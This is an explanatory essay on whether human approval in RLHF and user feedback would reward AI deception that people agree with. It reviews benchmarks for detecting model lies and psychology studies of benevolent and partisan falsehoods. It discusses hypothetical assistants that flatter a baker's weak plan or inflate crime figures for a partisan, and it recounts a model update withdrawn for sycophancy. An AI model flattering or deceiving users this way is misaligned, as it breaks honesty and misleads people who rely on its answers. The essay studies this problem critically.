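# Would users and raters reward AI systems for deception they agree with?

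## What counts as deception a person agrees with, and how approval trains an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies train partly on human approval. People compare the assistant's answers or react to them with a click, and the company uses these judgments to make the kinds of answers people like more common. Approval is a useful guide to qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or clarity. It is a less reliable guide to truth because people sometimes like false answers, and training on their approval can make those answers more common too.

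Suppose a woman shows an assistant her plan for a bakery. The plan is weak because the rent would exceed her expected sales, but the assistant tells her it is strong. A man with firm political loyalties asks the assistant how violent crime has changed in his state since the other party took office. Crime has fallen slightly, but the assistant tells him it has risen by 30 percent, which suits his side. Both users click the thumbs-up. Whether either of them has rewarded deception depends partly on how the assistant came to give the answer and partly on what the user knew when they clicked.

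### Lies, honest mistakes and misleading truths

Philosophers don't agree on a single definition of lying. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they tell someone something they believe to be false and intend the listener to believe it. The definition depends on the speaker's belief, so if the assistant gave the 30 percent figure because its training text contained a wrong table, it made an honest mistake. A person can also lie by saying something that turns out to be true, like the prisoner in a Jean-Paul Sartre story who tries to mislead his captors about where his comrade is hiding and accidentally names the right place. A lie also remains a lie when the listener doesn't believe it, so the assistant may have lied to the baker even if she privately doubts the praise.

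Deception here means causing, or trying to cause, a belief that the speaker thinks is false, whether by lying or by misleading selection and emphasis. Philosophers usually reserve the word for attempts that succeed, but including failed attempts makes more sense for AI training, where a click rewards the answer whether or not it fooled anyone. The assistant could have deceived the baker without saying anything false, by praising her recipes and location and leaving out the rent. It could have given the partisan a true figure for the one city where crime rose. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter. Many also count it as deception to keep someone in a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. This fits the baker, who probably already thought her plan was good.

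The definition of deception needs a limit, or it would include every tactful answer. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, treats silence as concealment only if the model knew the missing fact, the fact mattered, and leaving it out would give the user a false impression. Politeness, brevity and real uncertainty do not count as deceptive vagueness. An assistant that gently tells the baker her rent looks too high has not deceived her.

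All of this depends on what the speaker believes, and the idea of belief is hard to apply to a language model. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, avoids the problem by counting behaviour as deceptive if it leads people to false beliefs and benefits the system, whatever the system's internal states. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps the older requirement of a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Applying that requirement means finding out what a model considers false, and Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a workable method in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms, without pressure, and treat a consistent reply as its belief. If the model contradicts that belief under pressure, they count the statement as a lie. If the neutral replies are inconsistent, they record no belief and no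 lie.

One can easily check whether the crime figure was a lie by asking the same assistant in new conversations with no hint of politics. If it reports the slight fall, the 30 percent rise was a lie by this measure, but if it reports a 30 percent rise to everybody, it was a mistake. The bakery plan is harder to check because "strong" is a judgment, and Ren and colleagues confine their test to verifiable facts. But one can present the plan as a stranger's work and ask for its weaknesses. If the assistant then immediately points to the rent, its earlier praise looks like a lie.

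This check can go wrong because a prompt can change what a model takes to be true, so the model may be honest even when it seems to contradict itself (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*). This could happen if the partisan had pasted in an article about a crime wave. Under the grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), ordinary errors of fact and reasoning don't count as deception, and a contradiction alone is too little evidence of it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also distinguish learned reflexes from acts meant to influence someone's beliefs. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door, whose owner thinks it needs the toilet when it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Flattery from a chatbot may well be a similar reflex. The difference between a reflex and a plan is essential for catching a model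 that plots against its developers, but it matters less here because approval can strengthen either.

### Benevolent lies, congenial falsehoods and sycophancy

A benevolent lie, which psychologists also call a prosocial lie, is meant to help or spare the person who hears it. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband tells his wife that her new dress looks good on her, although he finds it ugly and too tight. The encyclopedia contrasts such lies with polite formulas, like a servant saying "Madam is not at home", which deceives nobody if the visitor understands that Madam does not want company.

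The praise for the bakery is a benevolent lie if the assistant's neutral assessment would have been unfavorable. "Benevolent" describes the intention, and the result may still be harmful, as when a woman signs a lease because of the praise and loses her savings. An assistant may not have intentions in the full sense, in which case the word describes the purpose a person would naturally read into the answer. The crime figure hardly qualifies as benevolent, since it spares the partisan nothing and helps him only in an argument.

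The 30 percent claim is a congenial falsehood, which is a false statement that supports the political or moral side of the person judging it. A congenial falsehood can be an honest mistake rather than a lie. Whether it is congenial depends on who is judging, so the 30 percent claim is congenial to the partisan but unwelcome to a supporter of the governing party. The bakery praise is welcome to the baker, but it isn't a congenial falsehood because it supports no political or moral side.

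Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. One answer cannot establish a tendency, so one would also have to know whether the assistant tells the governing party's supporters that crime fell. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, excluding errors the model would make without that cue. Such agreement counts whether or not the model represents the belief as false, so a sycophantic answer may or may not be deceptive. They note that other researchers use the word more broadly, for instance for emotional validation or for praise beyond what the work deserves, even when the answer contains no factual error.

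### How a choice between answers changes the assistant

The usual method for training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. A company first trains a language model to follow instructions. It then collects preference data, which are records of the answers people chose from two or more options, and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. Finally, it adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

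Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. From these comparisons, the reward model learned to give an answer to a prompt a single score, higher for the kinds of answers the contractors preferred. The assistant then wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

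In that last step the reward model stands in for the contractors. A contractor who prefers the flattering reply to one baker therefore influences replies to plans that no person will ever rate. The mathematics of reward learning describes when a slight bias in the ratings becomes a habit of the model. The preference record also contains little information, since a bare record that a rater preferred A to B does not include the reason. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to seem better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all of them may be false.

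Companies no longer rely on human choices alone. In mathematics, for example, software can often check an answer and reward it automatically. AI models also supply part of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown, although leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company considers when designing rewards. A check for correctness could catch the false crime figure if it had access to the official statistics. It is hard to imagine an equally simple check for "your plan is strong", so approval probably influences the reward more there.

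### What users and raters see

Users talk to the assistant for their own purposes and may rate its answers. Companies and researchers recruit raters to compare or score answers for training or testing. Users and raters can approve of the same false answer, but they have different information when they judge it.

The baker usually sees a single answer, although ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two and asked which they prefer. She sees only her own conversation, so she cannot compare the praise with a franker reply the assistant might have given. Nobody tells her how to judge, and she may not click a feedback button at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned such clicks into a reward. Users of its chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand, and Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which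 answers would get one. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. In other products, the company may use clicks only to compare models, not to train them.

A rater typically sees a set of instructions, a prompt that someone else wrote, and several answers to it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone. The rater has no money in the bakery, is not the person being flattered, and may see the frank answer right next to the flattering one. Raters also have their own political views, so a crime figure that pleases the user may please or annoy the rater, depending on whether they share the user's politics.

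Some companies let raters hold the conversation themselves, which puts them closer to the user's position. Lambert lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, but it makes long conversations impractical to rate because someone has to choose an answer before the next turn can begin.

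Instructions can also lead raters to reward falsehoods without liking them. When collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. For the final tests, they reversed this priority on most tasks. Even then, raters were supposed to favour a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice.

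### Four reasons why a false answer can win

The person who judges an answer, whether user or rater, may approve of a falsehood for very different reasons.

| Why the false answer wins | The bakery plan | The crime figure | Approval of deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge does not notice the falsehood | The baker believes that her plan is strong | The partisan believes that crime rose by 30 percent | No |
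| The judge notices it and tolerates it | A rater sees the problem with the rent but picks the answer for its good advice on suppliers | A rater knows that the figure is wrong but picks the answer because the rest is thorough | Yes |
| The judge notices it and prefers it | A rater thinks that a beginner needs encouragement more than the truth | A rater thinks that the inflated figure will help the right side win | Yes |
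| The judge likes only the tone | The baker enjoys the warmth and hardly considers the verdict | The partisan enjoys the confident style and hardly considers the number | No |

A single choice may not show whether a judge preferred a falsehood or merely tolerated it. One way to tell is to offer the judge a true answer that is just as thorough, clear and warm as the false one. The judge will switch to the true answer if they merely tolerated the falsehood, but not if they preferred it. A similar comparison identifies a judge who cares only about tone, because that person will be about equally happy with a warm true answer and a warm false one.

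A user can also both miss an error and like the tone of the response. Han and colleagues observed that Meta's users tended to give hearts to encouraging messages, friendly farewells, and factual answers that seemed correct. The resulting reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A heart given to a cheerful but wrong answer still counts in favour of the error, even though the user has not endorsed it.

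All four reasons produce the same record, that the false answer won, and the reward model learns from it in the same way. But the reason matters when someone tries to fix the problem. Better fact-checking would help a rater who missed the false crime figure, but not one who recognised the figure as false and chose it for that reason.

### What a direct test requires

A study of whether people would reward deception they agree with has to meet two conditions. First, the judge must know when judging that the statement is false, because otherwise approval may only mean that the judge was fooled. Second, the judge must be rating an AI assistant's answer or choosing between answers, because training uses those judgments. Someone who finds white lies between friends acceptable might still rate an assistant lower for telling one, and someone who considers a lie wrong might still give it a thumbs-up.

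To approve of deception, a judge must at least know that the claim is false. But a judge who knows that the crime figure is wrong may still think it is an honest mistake, and so approve of an error but not of deception. A stricter test would also require that the assistant give the correct figure when the conversation doesn't reveal anyone's politics.

The two conditions are harder to combine for users than for raters. A baker who already knows that her plan is weak will not be deceived by the praise, even though it is still an attempt to deceive her. A researcher would have to let her read the praise, show her the problem with the rent, and only then ask for a rating. With a rater, the researcher only has to print the official crime statistics beside two answers of equal length and warmth, one with the true figure and one with a false figure that fits the rater's views, and ask which is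 better. But the printed statistics also remind the rater that accuracy matters, so the rater may judge more strictly than someone who does not see them.

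## How people judge benevolent lies told by people and by machines

Psychologists who study benevolent lies usually tell participants that a statement is false, so those who approve of the lie have not been fooled by it. But most of the liars are people, and participants rate a person's character or choose a partner instead of scoring an assistant's answer. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about AI training. They are most useful for learning why people approve of some lies, because we can then ask whether the same reasons apply to an assistant's lies.

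Benevolent lies can be about serious matters. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) cites a study in which over 55 percent of doctors described prognoses more favourably than the facts warranted, and over 10 percent told patients explicit lies.

### Kind liars and selfish truth-tellers

Earlier research on deception had mostly studied lies told for personal gain, such as cheating on taxes. Levine and Schweitzer suspected that people in those studies objected to the selfishness more than to the lying. They used a two-player game to separate the two. A computer shows one player, the Sender, a number from 1 to 5, and the Sender reports a number to the other player, the Receiver. The Receiver then picks a number, knowing only what the Sender reported. If the Receiver picks the true number, the Sender gets $2 and the Receiver gets nothing. If the Receiver picks a wrong number, the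 Sender gets $1.75 and the Receiver gets $1. A Sender who lies therefore gives up 25 cents so that the Receiver can get $1.

In the first experiment, 196 people each read about one Sender and rated that person on seven-point scales. On average, they rated liars higher than truth-tellers for moral character (5.03 against 4.30). They knew who had lied, since they rated the liars much lower for honesty (3.50 against 5.06).

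This comparison favours the liar because the truth-teller is selfish. In a second experiment, with 211 people, Levine and Schweitzer reversed the payments for half of the Senders, so that telling the truth became the generous choice. Generous truth-tellers received the highest moral ratings (5.59), followed by generous liars (4.80), selfish truth-tellers (4.31) and selfish liars (3.16). People still valued honesty, rating truth-tellers above liars with the same intentions. They preferred the liar only when the liar was generous and the truth-teller was selfish.

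The same experiment also separated intentions from results. The computer sometimes replaced the Sender's message with the opposite one, so a Sender who meant to help ended up hurting the Receiver. This did not change the moral ratings. If people judge assistants the same way, they may forgive the false praise for the bakery plan even after the bakery fails, provided they believe the assistant meant well.

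A third experiment, with 269 people recruited online, varied who gained from the lie. People rated liars above truth-tellers when the lie helped the Receiver (4.88 against 3.90) and below them when it did not (3.62 against 4.64). Whether the lie cost the Sender money made no difference. This matters for AI because an assistant gives up nothing when it flatters someone.

### Trusting someone's goodwill and trusting their word

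A person might find a liar kind and still not trust them. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) tested this in *Prosocial lies* with a trust game. One player starts with a dollar and can keep it or pass it to a partner. If they pass it, it becomes three dollars, and the partner can return half or keep everything. Passing the dollar makes sense only if the player expects the partner to share.

Before the trust game, 121 people played the Receiver in a version of the lying game that used a coin flip. They then learned that their partner had told them either a generous lie or a selfish truth. Of those whose partner had lied, 56 percent passed the dollar, compared with 32 percent of those whose partner had been honest. Gratitude could have explained this result, so in a second experiment 257 people played with a partner who had lied or told the truth to somebody else. Again, more people passed the dollar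 to a liar (39 percent) than to a truth-teller (21 percent). In another experiment, the lie helped the Receiver and also earned the liar an extra 25 cents. Of those whose partner had lied, 59 percent trusted them, compared with 36 percent of those whose partner had told the truth.

The largest experiment had 974 participants and compared generous and selfish Senders who lied or told the truth. It also had control groups who did not learn what the Sender had done.

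| What the partner had done | Share of participants who trusted the partner with money |
|---|---|
| Told a generous lie | 71% |
| Told a generous truth | 66% |
| Unknown | 44% and 49% in two control groups |
| Told a selfish truth | 28% |
| Told a selfish lie | 22% |

Once people knew whether the partner was generous or selfish, knowing whether the partner had lied hardly affected their decision. Generous liars also did better than partners in the control groups, about whom people knew nothing, so people were not only punishing selfish truth-tellers.

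But the trust game measures only whether people expect to be treated well. The baker who shows her plan to an assistant also needs to know whether its answer is true. Levine and Schweitzer designed another game, Rely-or-Verify, to measure how willing people are to rely on what someone tells them. In that game, benevolent lies reduced trust. So if users found out that an assistant had flattered them, they could still think it meant well but stop trusting what it says.

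### Lies that prevent unnecessary harm

In these games, the lie provides an undisputed benefit, a dollar. Everyday lies are harder to judge because the truth may hurt now and help later. In *Community standards of deception* (2022), Levine proposed that people consider a lie ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm. The truth causes unnecessary harm if it hurts when told and has little practical value because the person cannot learn from it or act on it.

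In one of these experiments, reported by Jensen, Levine and colleagues in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, observers said whether lying or telling the truth was more ethical. The table shows the percentage who chose lying.

| | The truth has practical value | The truth has little practical value |
|---|---|---|
| The truth hurts now | 10.9% | 66.7% |
| The truth hardly hurts | 6.0% | 19.0% |

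Most people approved of lying only when the truth was both painful and useless, and even then a third did not. Lying about the bakery plan doesn't meet this test as long as the baker can still walk away from the lease. The truth about the rent would upset her but save her money, so observers like those Levine studied would mostly want her to hear it. Their answers might change if she had already signed the lease and could do nothing about the rent.

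Levine also looked for the everyday situations in which people apply this principle. A summary of the research by Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, lists eight. Many participants accepted lies to people who were emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth. They were also more accepting when a lie helped someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. The remaining cases were lies about trivial matters, matters of opinion and things the person could not control.

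Some people in these experiments imagined telling the lie, some imagined hearing it, and some judged it as outsiders. Most people in all three positions approved of lies that prevent unnecessary harm, which suggests that users and raters might agree about a particular lie if both knew the facts. However, someone who imagines hearing a lie already knows the truth and has not just found out that somebody misled them.

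People who are actually lied to can be less forgiving. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg studied paternalistic lies, which are well-meant lies that rest on a guess about what the other person wants. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* reports that such lies can cause strong resentment, and that people respond well only when the lie unequivocally benefits them, as when it earns them money. Liars did not improve their moral standing by saying afterwards that they had only meant to help, according to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*. An AI assistant usually has to guess too, since it may not know whether the baker wants encouragement or a warning, or whether she has already signed the lease.

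### Praise for the liar, preference for the honest critic

Cantarero and Białek (2025), in *Selective (dis)honesty*, asked people to judge liars and then choose which they would want to hear from. Their scenario resembles the one in the bakery plan. Two cooks, Kate and Amy, have each made a bad dish. Kate takes criticism well and Amy takes it badly. Four tasters each send both cooks a private message. One taster tells both cooks that their dish is good, and another tells both that it is not. A third adjusts to the cooks, telling Kate the truth and lying to Amy. The fourth lies to Kate and tells Amy the truth.

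In the first study, 296 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, rated all four tasters. In the second, 584 others rated the tasters and then chose one to judge a dish. Cantarero and Białek randomly assigned them to choose for themselves, for someone they knew nothing about, or for someone who takes negative feedback very personally. The table shows ratings from the first study and choices from the second.

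| Taster | Moral rating (of 7) | Trustworthiness (of 7) | Chosen for oneself | Chosen for an unspecified person | Chosen for a vulnerable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to both cooks | 5.21 | 3.70 | 16.8% | 12.4% | 22.3% |
| Tells both the truth | 4.77 | 5.53 | 58.9% | 64.4% | 52.3% |
| Lies only to Amy | 5.06 | 4.19 | 14.7% | 9.3% | 19.2% |
| Lies only to Kate | 3.73 | 3.38 | 9.6% | 13.9% | 6.2% |

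People gave the consistent liar the highest moral rating but trusted the honest taster far more, and most chose the honest taster. They chose in much the same way for themselves and for an unspecified person, although Cantarero and Białek had expected them to want honesty for themselves and kindness for others. They chose the consistent liar or the taster who spared Amy more often only when they knew that the other person was vulnerable, and even then just over half wanted the honest taster. In a separate study, 70 percent of 213 people chose the honest taster for themselves.

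The liar's higher moral rating may mainly mean that people found the liar gentler. Cantarero and Białek averaged four scales to get this rating, two of which ran from merciless to empathetic and from violent to peaceful. A person who praises a bad dish naturally scores well on both. On the scale from bad to good, the liar scored 4.91 and the honest taster 5.00, which is not a significant difference. This objection applies less to Levine and Schweitzer, who asked directly whether the Sender was moral, ethical and a good person.

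Participants also saw little benefit to the cooks in the liar's feedback, rating it about as harmful as the honest taster's (3.72 against 3.62, where higher means more harmful). They rated the feedback least harmful when the taster told Kate the truth and lied to Amy (3.16).

Moral ratings and choices plausibly differ because they serve different purposes. A moral rating describes the taster, and people can admire someone's kindness without needing it. When choosing a taster, the cook has yet to hear the verdict, and would learn very little from the praise of someone who also praises bad dishes. Similarly, a user learns very little from an assistant that calls every business plan strong.

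Companies get both kinds of judgment from their users. When people decide which assistant to subscribe to, they are choosing a source of future answers, so their preference for honesty should carry more weight. When they click thumbs-up on a single answer, they may be responding mainly to its kindness, and they usually don't know whether it is true. If so, people could reward flattery with their clicks but still look for honesty when choosing an assistant. The cooking experiments cannot confirm this because no participant rated a message addressed to them. Trials with live assistants are a better test.

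Cantarero and Białek acknowledge that they used only one scenario and that people's choices were hypothetical, since no one had actually cooked a dish. A bad dish also matters much less than a bad lease. People might want honesty even more if they had money at risk, or less if they had spent months on the work being judged.

### Approving of a lie and endorsing honesty as a policy

Many people who approve of particular lies also say that honesty is the best policy. To test an explanation for this, Jensen and colleagues described an employee who asks a colleague about an ill-fitting suit just before giving an important presentation. About half of the 199 participants judged what the colleague should do in two cases. When the employee had no other suit to change into, 55 percent thought lying was the most ethical choice, but 78 percent favoured the truth when the employee could still change.

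The other participants did not know whether the employee had another suit to change into. They could recommend telling the truth, lying, or finding out first. Finding out had no downside, and the first group's answers show that the information mattered to many people. But 58 percent recommended telling the truth without finding out, while 29 percent recommended finding out and 13 percent recommended lying.

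Jensen and colleagues explain this as a wish to avoid the worst outcome. People consider a harmful lie much worse than a harmful truth. Someone who always tells the truth will sometimes miss the chance to tell a kind lie, but will never tell a harmful one. If they first considered what effect the truth would have, they might tell a kind lie, but they might also misjudge the situation or give in to temptation and tell a harmful one.

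In an experiment with 240 people, they tested whether this affects trust. Each participant learned about a player who had to report a coin flip, knowing that the report would earn or cost someone else a dollar. Some players reported the result truthfully without checking how it would affect the other person. Others asked to see the consequences first. The player then advised the participant on how much money was in a jar. On average, participants moved about 68 percent of the way from their own guess towards the advice of players who had not checked, and about 52 percent towards the advice of those who had. Participants also rated the players who had not checked as somewhat more moral (4.37 against 4.06). In a further experiment, the preference for players who had not checked weakened when people could be certain that checking would not lead to a harmful lie.

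These results reveal a problem with rating one answer at a time. If raters judged many questions like the one about the suit as the participants did, the comforting lie would win narrowly when the prompt says the employee has no other suit, and the truth would win easily when the employee can still change. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn to decide whether to lie based on the consequences. None of the raters would have voted for such an assistant, since each approved only a single lie, and people trusted advice less when it came from a person who decides this way.

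Raters may be less inclined to choose the lie if they know little about the user. A rater who reads only "How does this suit look?" knows as little as the participants who knew nothing about a second suit, and only 13 percent of them recommended lying. Raters are therefore more likely to vote for comforting lies when a prompt describes a hopeless situation in detail.

People also reward professed honesty, even from someone who has lied. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. In the first, 1,021 people read an interview with an invented politician from their own party. He took either an absolute position on honesty, such as that it is never okay for a politician to lie, or a flexible one, such as that it is sometimes okay. Participants then learned that he had lied about the source of his campaign money.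 They considered the absolutist more hypocritical than the flexible politician, but also more moral, and they were more willing to vote for him and expected him to be more honest in future. Levine, who worked on the study, told the psychology podcast Hidden Brain that the result shocked the researchers.

In related surveys, only 8 percent of 130 people in Chicago parks and 10 percent of 154 people in a university laboratory said they believed that lying is never okay. But 29 percent of the laboratory group said they would take this position in public if they wanted to win people's trust. Even participants who believed that lying is sometimes acceptable thought less of someone who said so.

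Huppert and colleagues studied human speakers, but their results suggest that users could misplace their trust in an AI assistant. An assistant that promises always to be honest and then flatters its users might keep more of their trust than one that admits to softening bad news. If so, high trust ratings would not prove that an assistant is honest. A company might also lose trust by openly allowing its assistant to tell white lies, a choice that companies address in their published rules.

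### A robot's lie to a woman with Alzheimer's disease

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people what they thought of deception by robots. Each participant read one of three short stories about a robot, rated their approval of its behaviour from −100 to +100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and then said how they would justify what it did.

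In one story, a robot helps care for Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Maria asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but she cannot remember this, and the truth might bring back painful memories. The robot tells her that he will be home soon. In another story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video during a guest's stay. In the third, a robot works in a shop where researchers are studying relationships between workers. While it helps a colleague, Anita, carry a couch, it complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her instead.

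| What the robot did | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Participants who said that nothing could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told Maria that her dead husband would be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 | 10 of 169 |
| Pretended to feel sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 38 of 166 |
| Secretly recorded a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 58 of 161 |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the robot's pretended soreness, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. Of those who read about Maria, 64 justified the lie by saying that it prevented harm, and another 34 by saying that it spared her feelings. People evidently had no difficulty seeing a kind purpose in a machine's lie.

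The lie to Maria meets nearly all of Levine's conditions. The truth would hurt and confuse Maria, she would probably forget it, and she could do nothing with it. This is about as strong a case for a benevolent lie as one could write, yet the average approval was only 22.7. Ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4, so a substantial minority must have disapproved. Approval would probably be lower for ordinary flattery, such as praise for a weak business plan, because the listener could act on the truth.

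The three stories differ in more than the type of deception. The recording takes place secretly in a private home, while the pretended soreness causes a second worker to do the robot's job. It is unclear how much of the disapproval was about these consequences. Rosero and colleagues also did not include a version in which a human carer told Maria the same lie, so the approval figure does not show whether people are more or less tolerant of lies from robots than of lies from humans. To find out, researchers would have to vary only whether a person or a machine tells the lie.

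People's dislike of the robot's pretended soreness may be directly relevant to assistants, because flattery often includes a claim about feelings. An assistant that writes "I'm so excited about your bakery!" praises the plan and also suggests that it feels excitement. Some users who would accept the praise as encouragement might object to the emotion if they thought it was pretended. But users may take such phrases as mere politeness, and the phrases don't result in anyone having to carry a couch, as the robot's claim did.

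### How ChatGPT users respond to misleading answers

In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and said it had given them deceptive answers. The researchers use "banal deception" to mean false or misleading output, whether or not the machine intended it. The most common complaint was oversimplification (54 percent). Others were outdated information (47 percent), factual errors (40 percent), misleading implications (27 percent) and invented stories (16 percent). Most of these would count here as mistakes or poor answers rather than deception, because they do not depend on what the model takes to be true.

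After such an experience, 54.1 percent continued to use ChatGPT as before, 38.6 percent used it less, and 7.3 percent stopped. These figures probably overstate people's tolerance, since anyone who had given up on ChatGPT more than six months earlier could not take part. Continued use also does not mean that people liked the false answers. They may keep using an unreliable assistant because it saves time, just as raters may choose a false answer because the rest of it is good. In interviews with 12 participants, people described becoming more cautious about what ChatGPT told them, though some came to trust it more as they discovered how useful it was.

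The survey is more informative about whom people hold responsible. Half of the participants blamed the designers or creators for misleading answers, 21 percent blamed ChatGPT itself, and 10 percent thought users should be accountable. People who read about Rosero's robots also sometimes attributed deception to humans as well as the robot. In the story about the secret recording, 111 of 161 participants named the property's owner or manager as another deceiver. But in the story about Maria, most people said that only the robot had deceived her, although 36 mentioned a programmer or developer.

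### Whether people would see an assistant's lie as kind

People approve of benevolent liars mainly because the liars seem kind. In one of their trust experiments, with 312 participants, Levine and Schweitzer found that generous behaviour affected trust through how kind a partner seemed, not through how deceptive the partner seemed. Whether people also approve of an AI assistant's benevolent lies therefore depends partly on whether they think those lies are kind.

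In the story about Maria, participants justified the lie by its effect on her, which they could do without believing that the robot cared. This suggests that a kind purpose can be enough, although some people may refuse to credit a machine with kindness because they believe it has no intentions. Only 14 participants answered the question about justification by referring to the robot's programming or its inability to deceive, compared with 46 for the story about the couch. People may be more likely to see a robot as a mere machine when it claims to have feelings than when it comforts someone.

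A more serious obstacle is that users may see the lie as the company's and suspect a commercial motive. If the baker thinks the assistant praised her plan so that she would stay subscribed, the praise starts to look like a selfish lie, the kind that people in Levine and Schweitzer's experiments condemned most strongly. Users might still accept a comforting answer that benefits the company if it does them some good too. In the trust games, people also trusted liars who made money from a lie, as long as it helped the other player. The praise for the bakery plan would fail this test because it helps the company at the baker's expense.

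Raters are also less likely than users to think about the company's motives, at least if the instructions present the task as comparing two texts. They might just ask which reply is kinder to the person who wrote the prompt. Levine and Schweitzer's results suggest there is a good chance that raters will choose a kind lie over a blunt truth, because the blunt answer may seem uncaring. In most cases, they would probably still prefer a kind truth to a kind lie. How often raters choose benevolent lies may therefore depend heavily on how well the assistant writes its honest answers.

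These predictions are based on studies of a narrow group of people. Levine and Schweitzer recruited their participants in a city in the northeastern United States or through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and Cantarero and Białek also used an American sample. People in cultures with different norms of politeness may find different lies acceptable. Participants in the trust games made real choices, but with only a few dollars at stake, and in most of the other experiments their answers had no consequences. None of the participants had asked for an honest opinion on a plan they had spent months on, then learned that the answer was meant to please them.

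## How people judge falsehoods that serve their own side

A congenial falsehood, such as the partisan's inflated crime figure, appeals to people because it supports their side, not because it is kind. Psychologists and sociologists have studied how people judge such claims, usually when politicians make them.

### Believing a falsehood and condoning it

*The Moral Psychology of Misinformation* (2022), a review by Effron and Helgason, distinguishes between believing misinformation and condoning it. People condone a claim when they recognise that it is false but excuse it. Only condoning counts as approval here, so the most useful studies are those in which people know the claim is false.

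Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's press secretary, falsely said in 2017 that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest crowd in history. Among Americans who knew this was false, Trump's supporters considered the statement less unethical than his opponents did. Effron and Helgason report that Democrats and Republicans both judge known falsehoods more leniently when they suit their politics.

Most studies compare supporters with opponents, which can show only whether supporters are more tolerant of a falsehood. A few also compare a false statement with a true one, which can show whether the falsehood earns the speaker extra approval.

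### Imagination, gist and repetition

Trump's officials also suggested that more people might have attended the inauguration in better weather. Effron's *It could have been true* (2018) tested whether thoughts like this make people more forgiving of falsehoods. Across three experiments, 2,783 participants judged political claims that fact-checkers had identified as false. Effron randomly assigned some participants to think about how the claim could have been true in other circumstances.

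When the claim suited their politics, these participants considered it less unethical to tell, wanted less punishment for the politician and thought better of the politician's character. When the claim went against their politics, the effect was significantly smaller and less reliable, partly because they found the imagined circumstances implausible. It didn't matter whether Effron supplied the circumstances or the participants invented them.

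The exercise did not reliably change people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, so belief in the claim probably doesn't explain why they became more forgiving. *It Might Become True* (Helgason and Effron, 2022) reports a similar effect in six experiments with 3,607 people. Those who had thought about how a falsehood might one day come true judged it less unethical and were more inclined to share it on social media.

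Helgason and Effron explain both effects by the gist of a claim, meaning its broader message. For example, the claim that guns kill 500 Americans a day is false, since the correct number is about a quarter of that. People who imagine that the number might someday reach 500 still know that it is wrong today. But imagining this makes the gist, that guns kill many Americans, seem truer to them, so they excuse the false number more easily. *'It's not literally true, but you get the gist'* (Langdon, Helgason and colleagues, 2024) argues that belief in the gist is also one reason people knowingly spread misinformation.

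Partisans who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether a falsehood's gist is true, or about whether a true gist excuses a false detail. The crime figure is harder to excuse than the number of gun deaths because it gets the direction of the change wrong. To excuse it, a partisan would have to fall back on a vaguer gist, such as "the governing party is soft on crime". He may find this easy, since people tend to imagine whatever lets them reach the moral judgment they prefer, as Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024) argue in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*. An assistant could even supply the excuse by adding that many crimes go unreported.

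Repetition also makes people more lenient. In experiments that Effron and Helgason review, participants saw fake news headlines clearly labelled as false. They considered a headline less unethical to publish or share if they had seen it earlier in the experiment, apparently because it made them less angry the second time. This happened whether or not the headline suited their politics. But people mostly come across misinformation that favours their own side, so in everyday life repetition probably makes them most lenient towards that kind.

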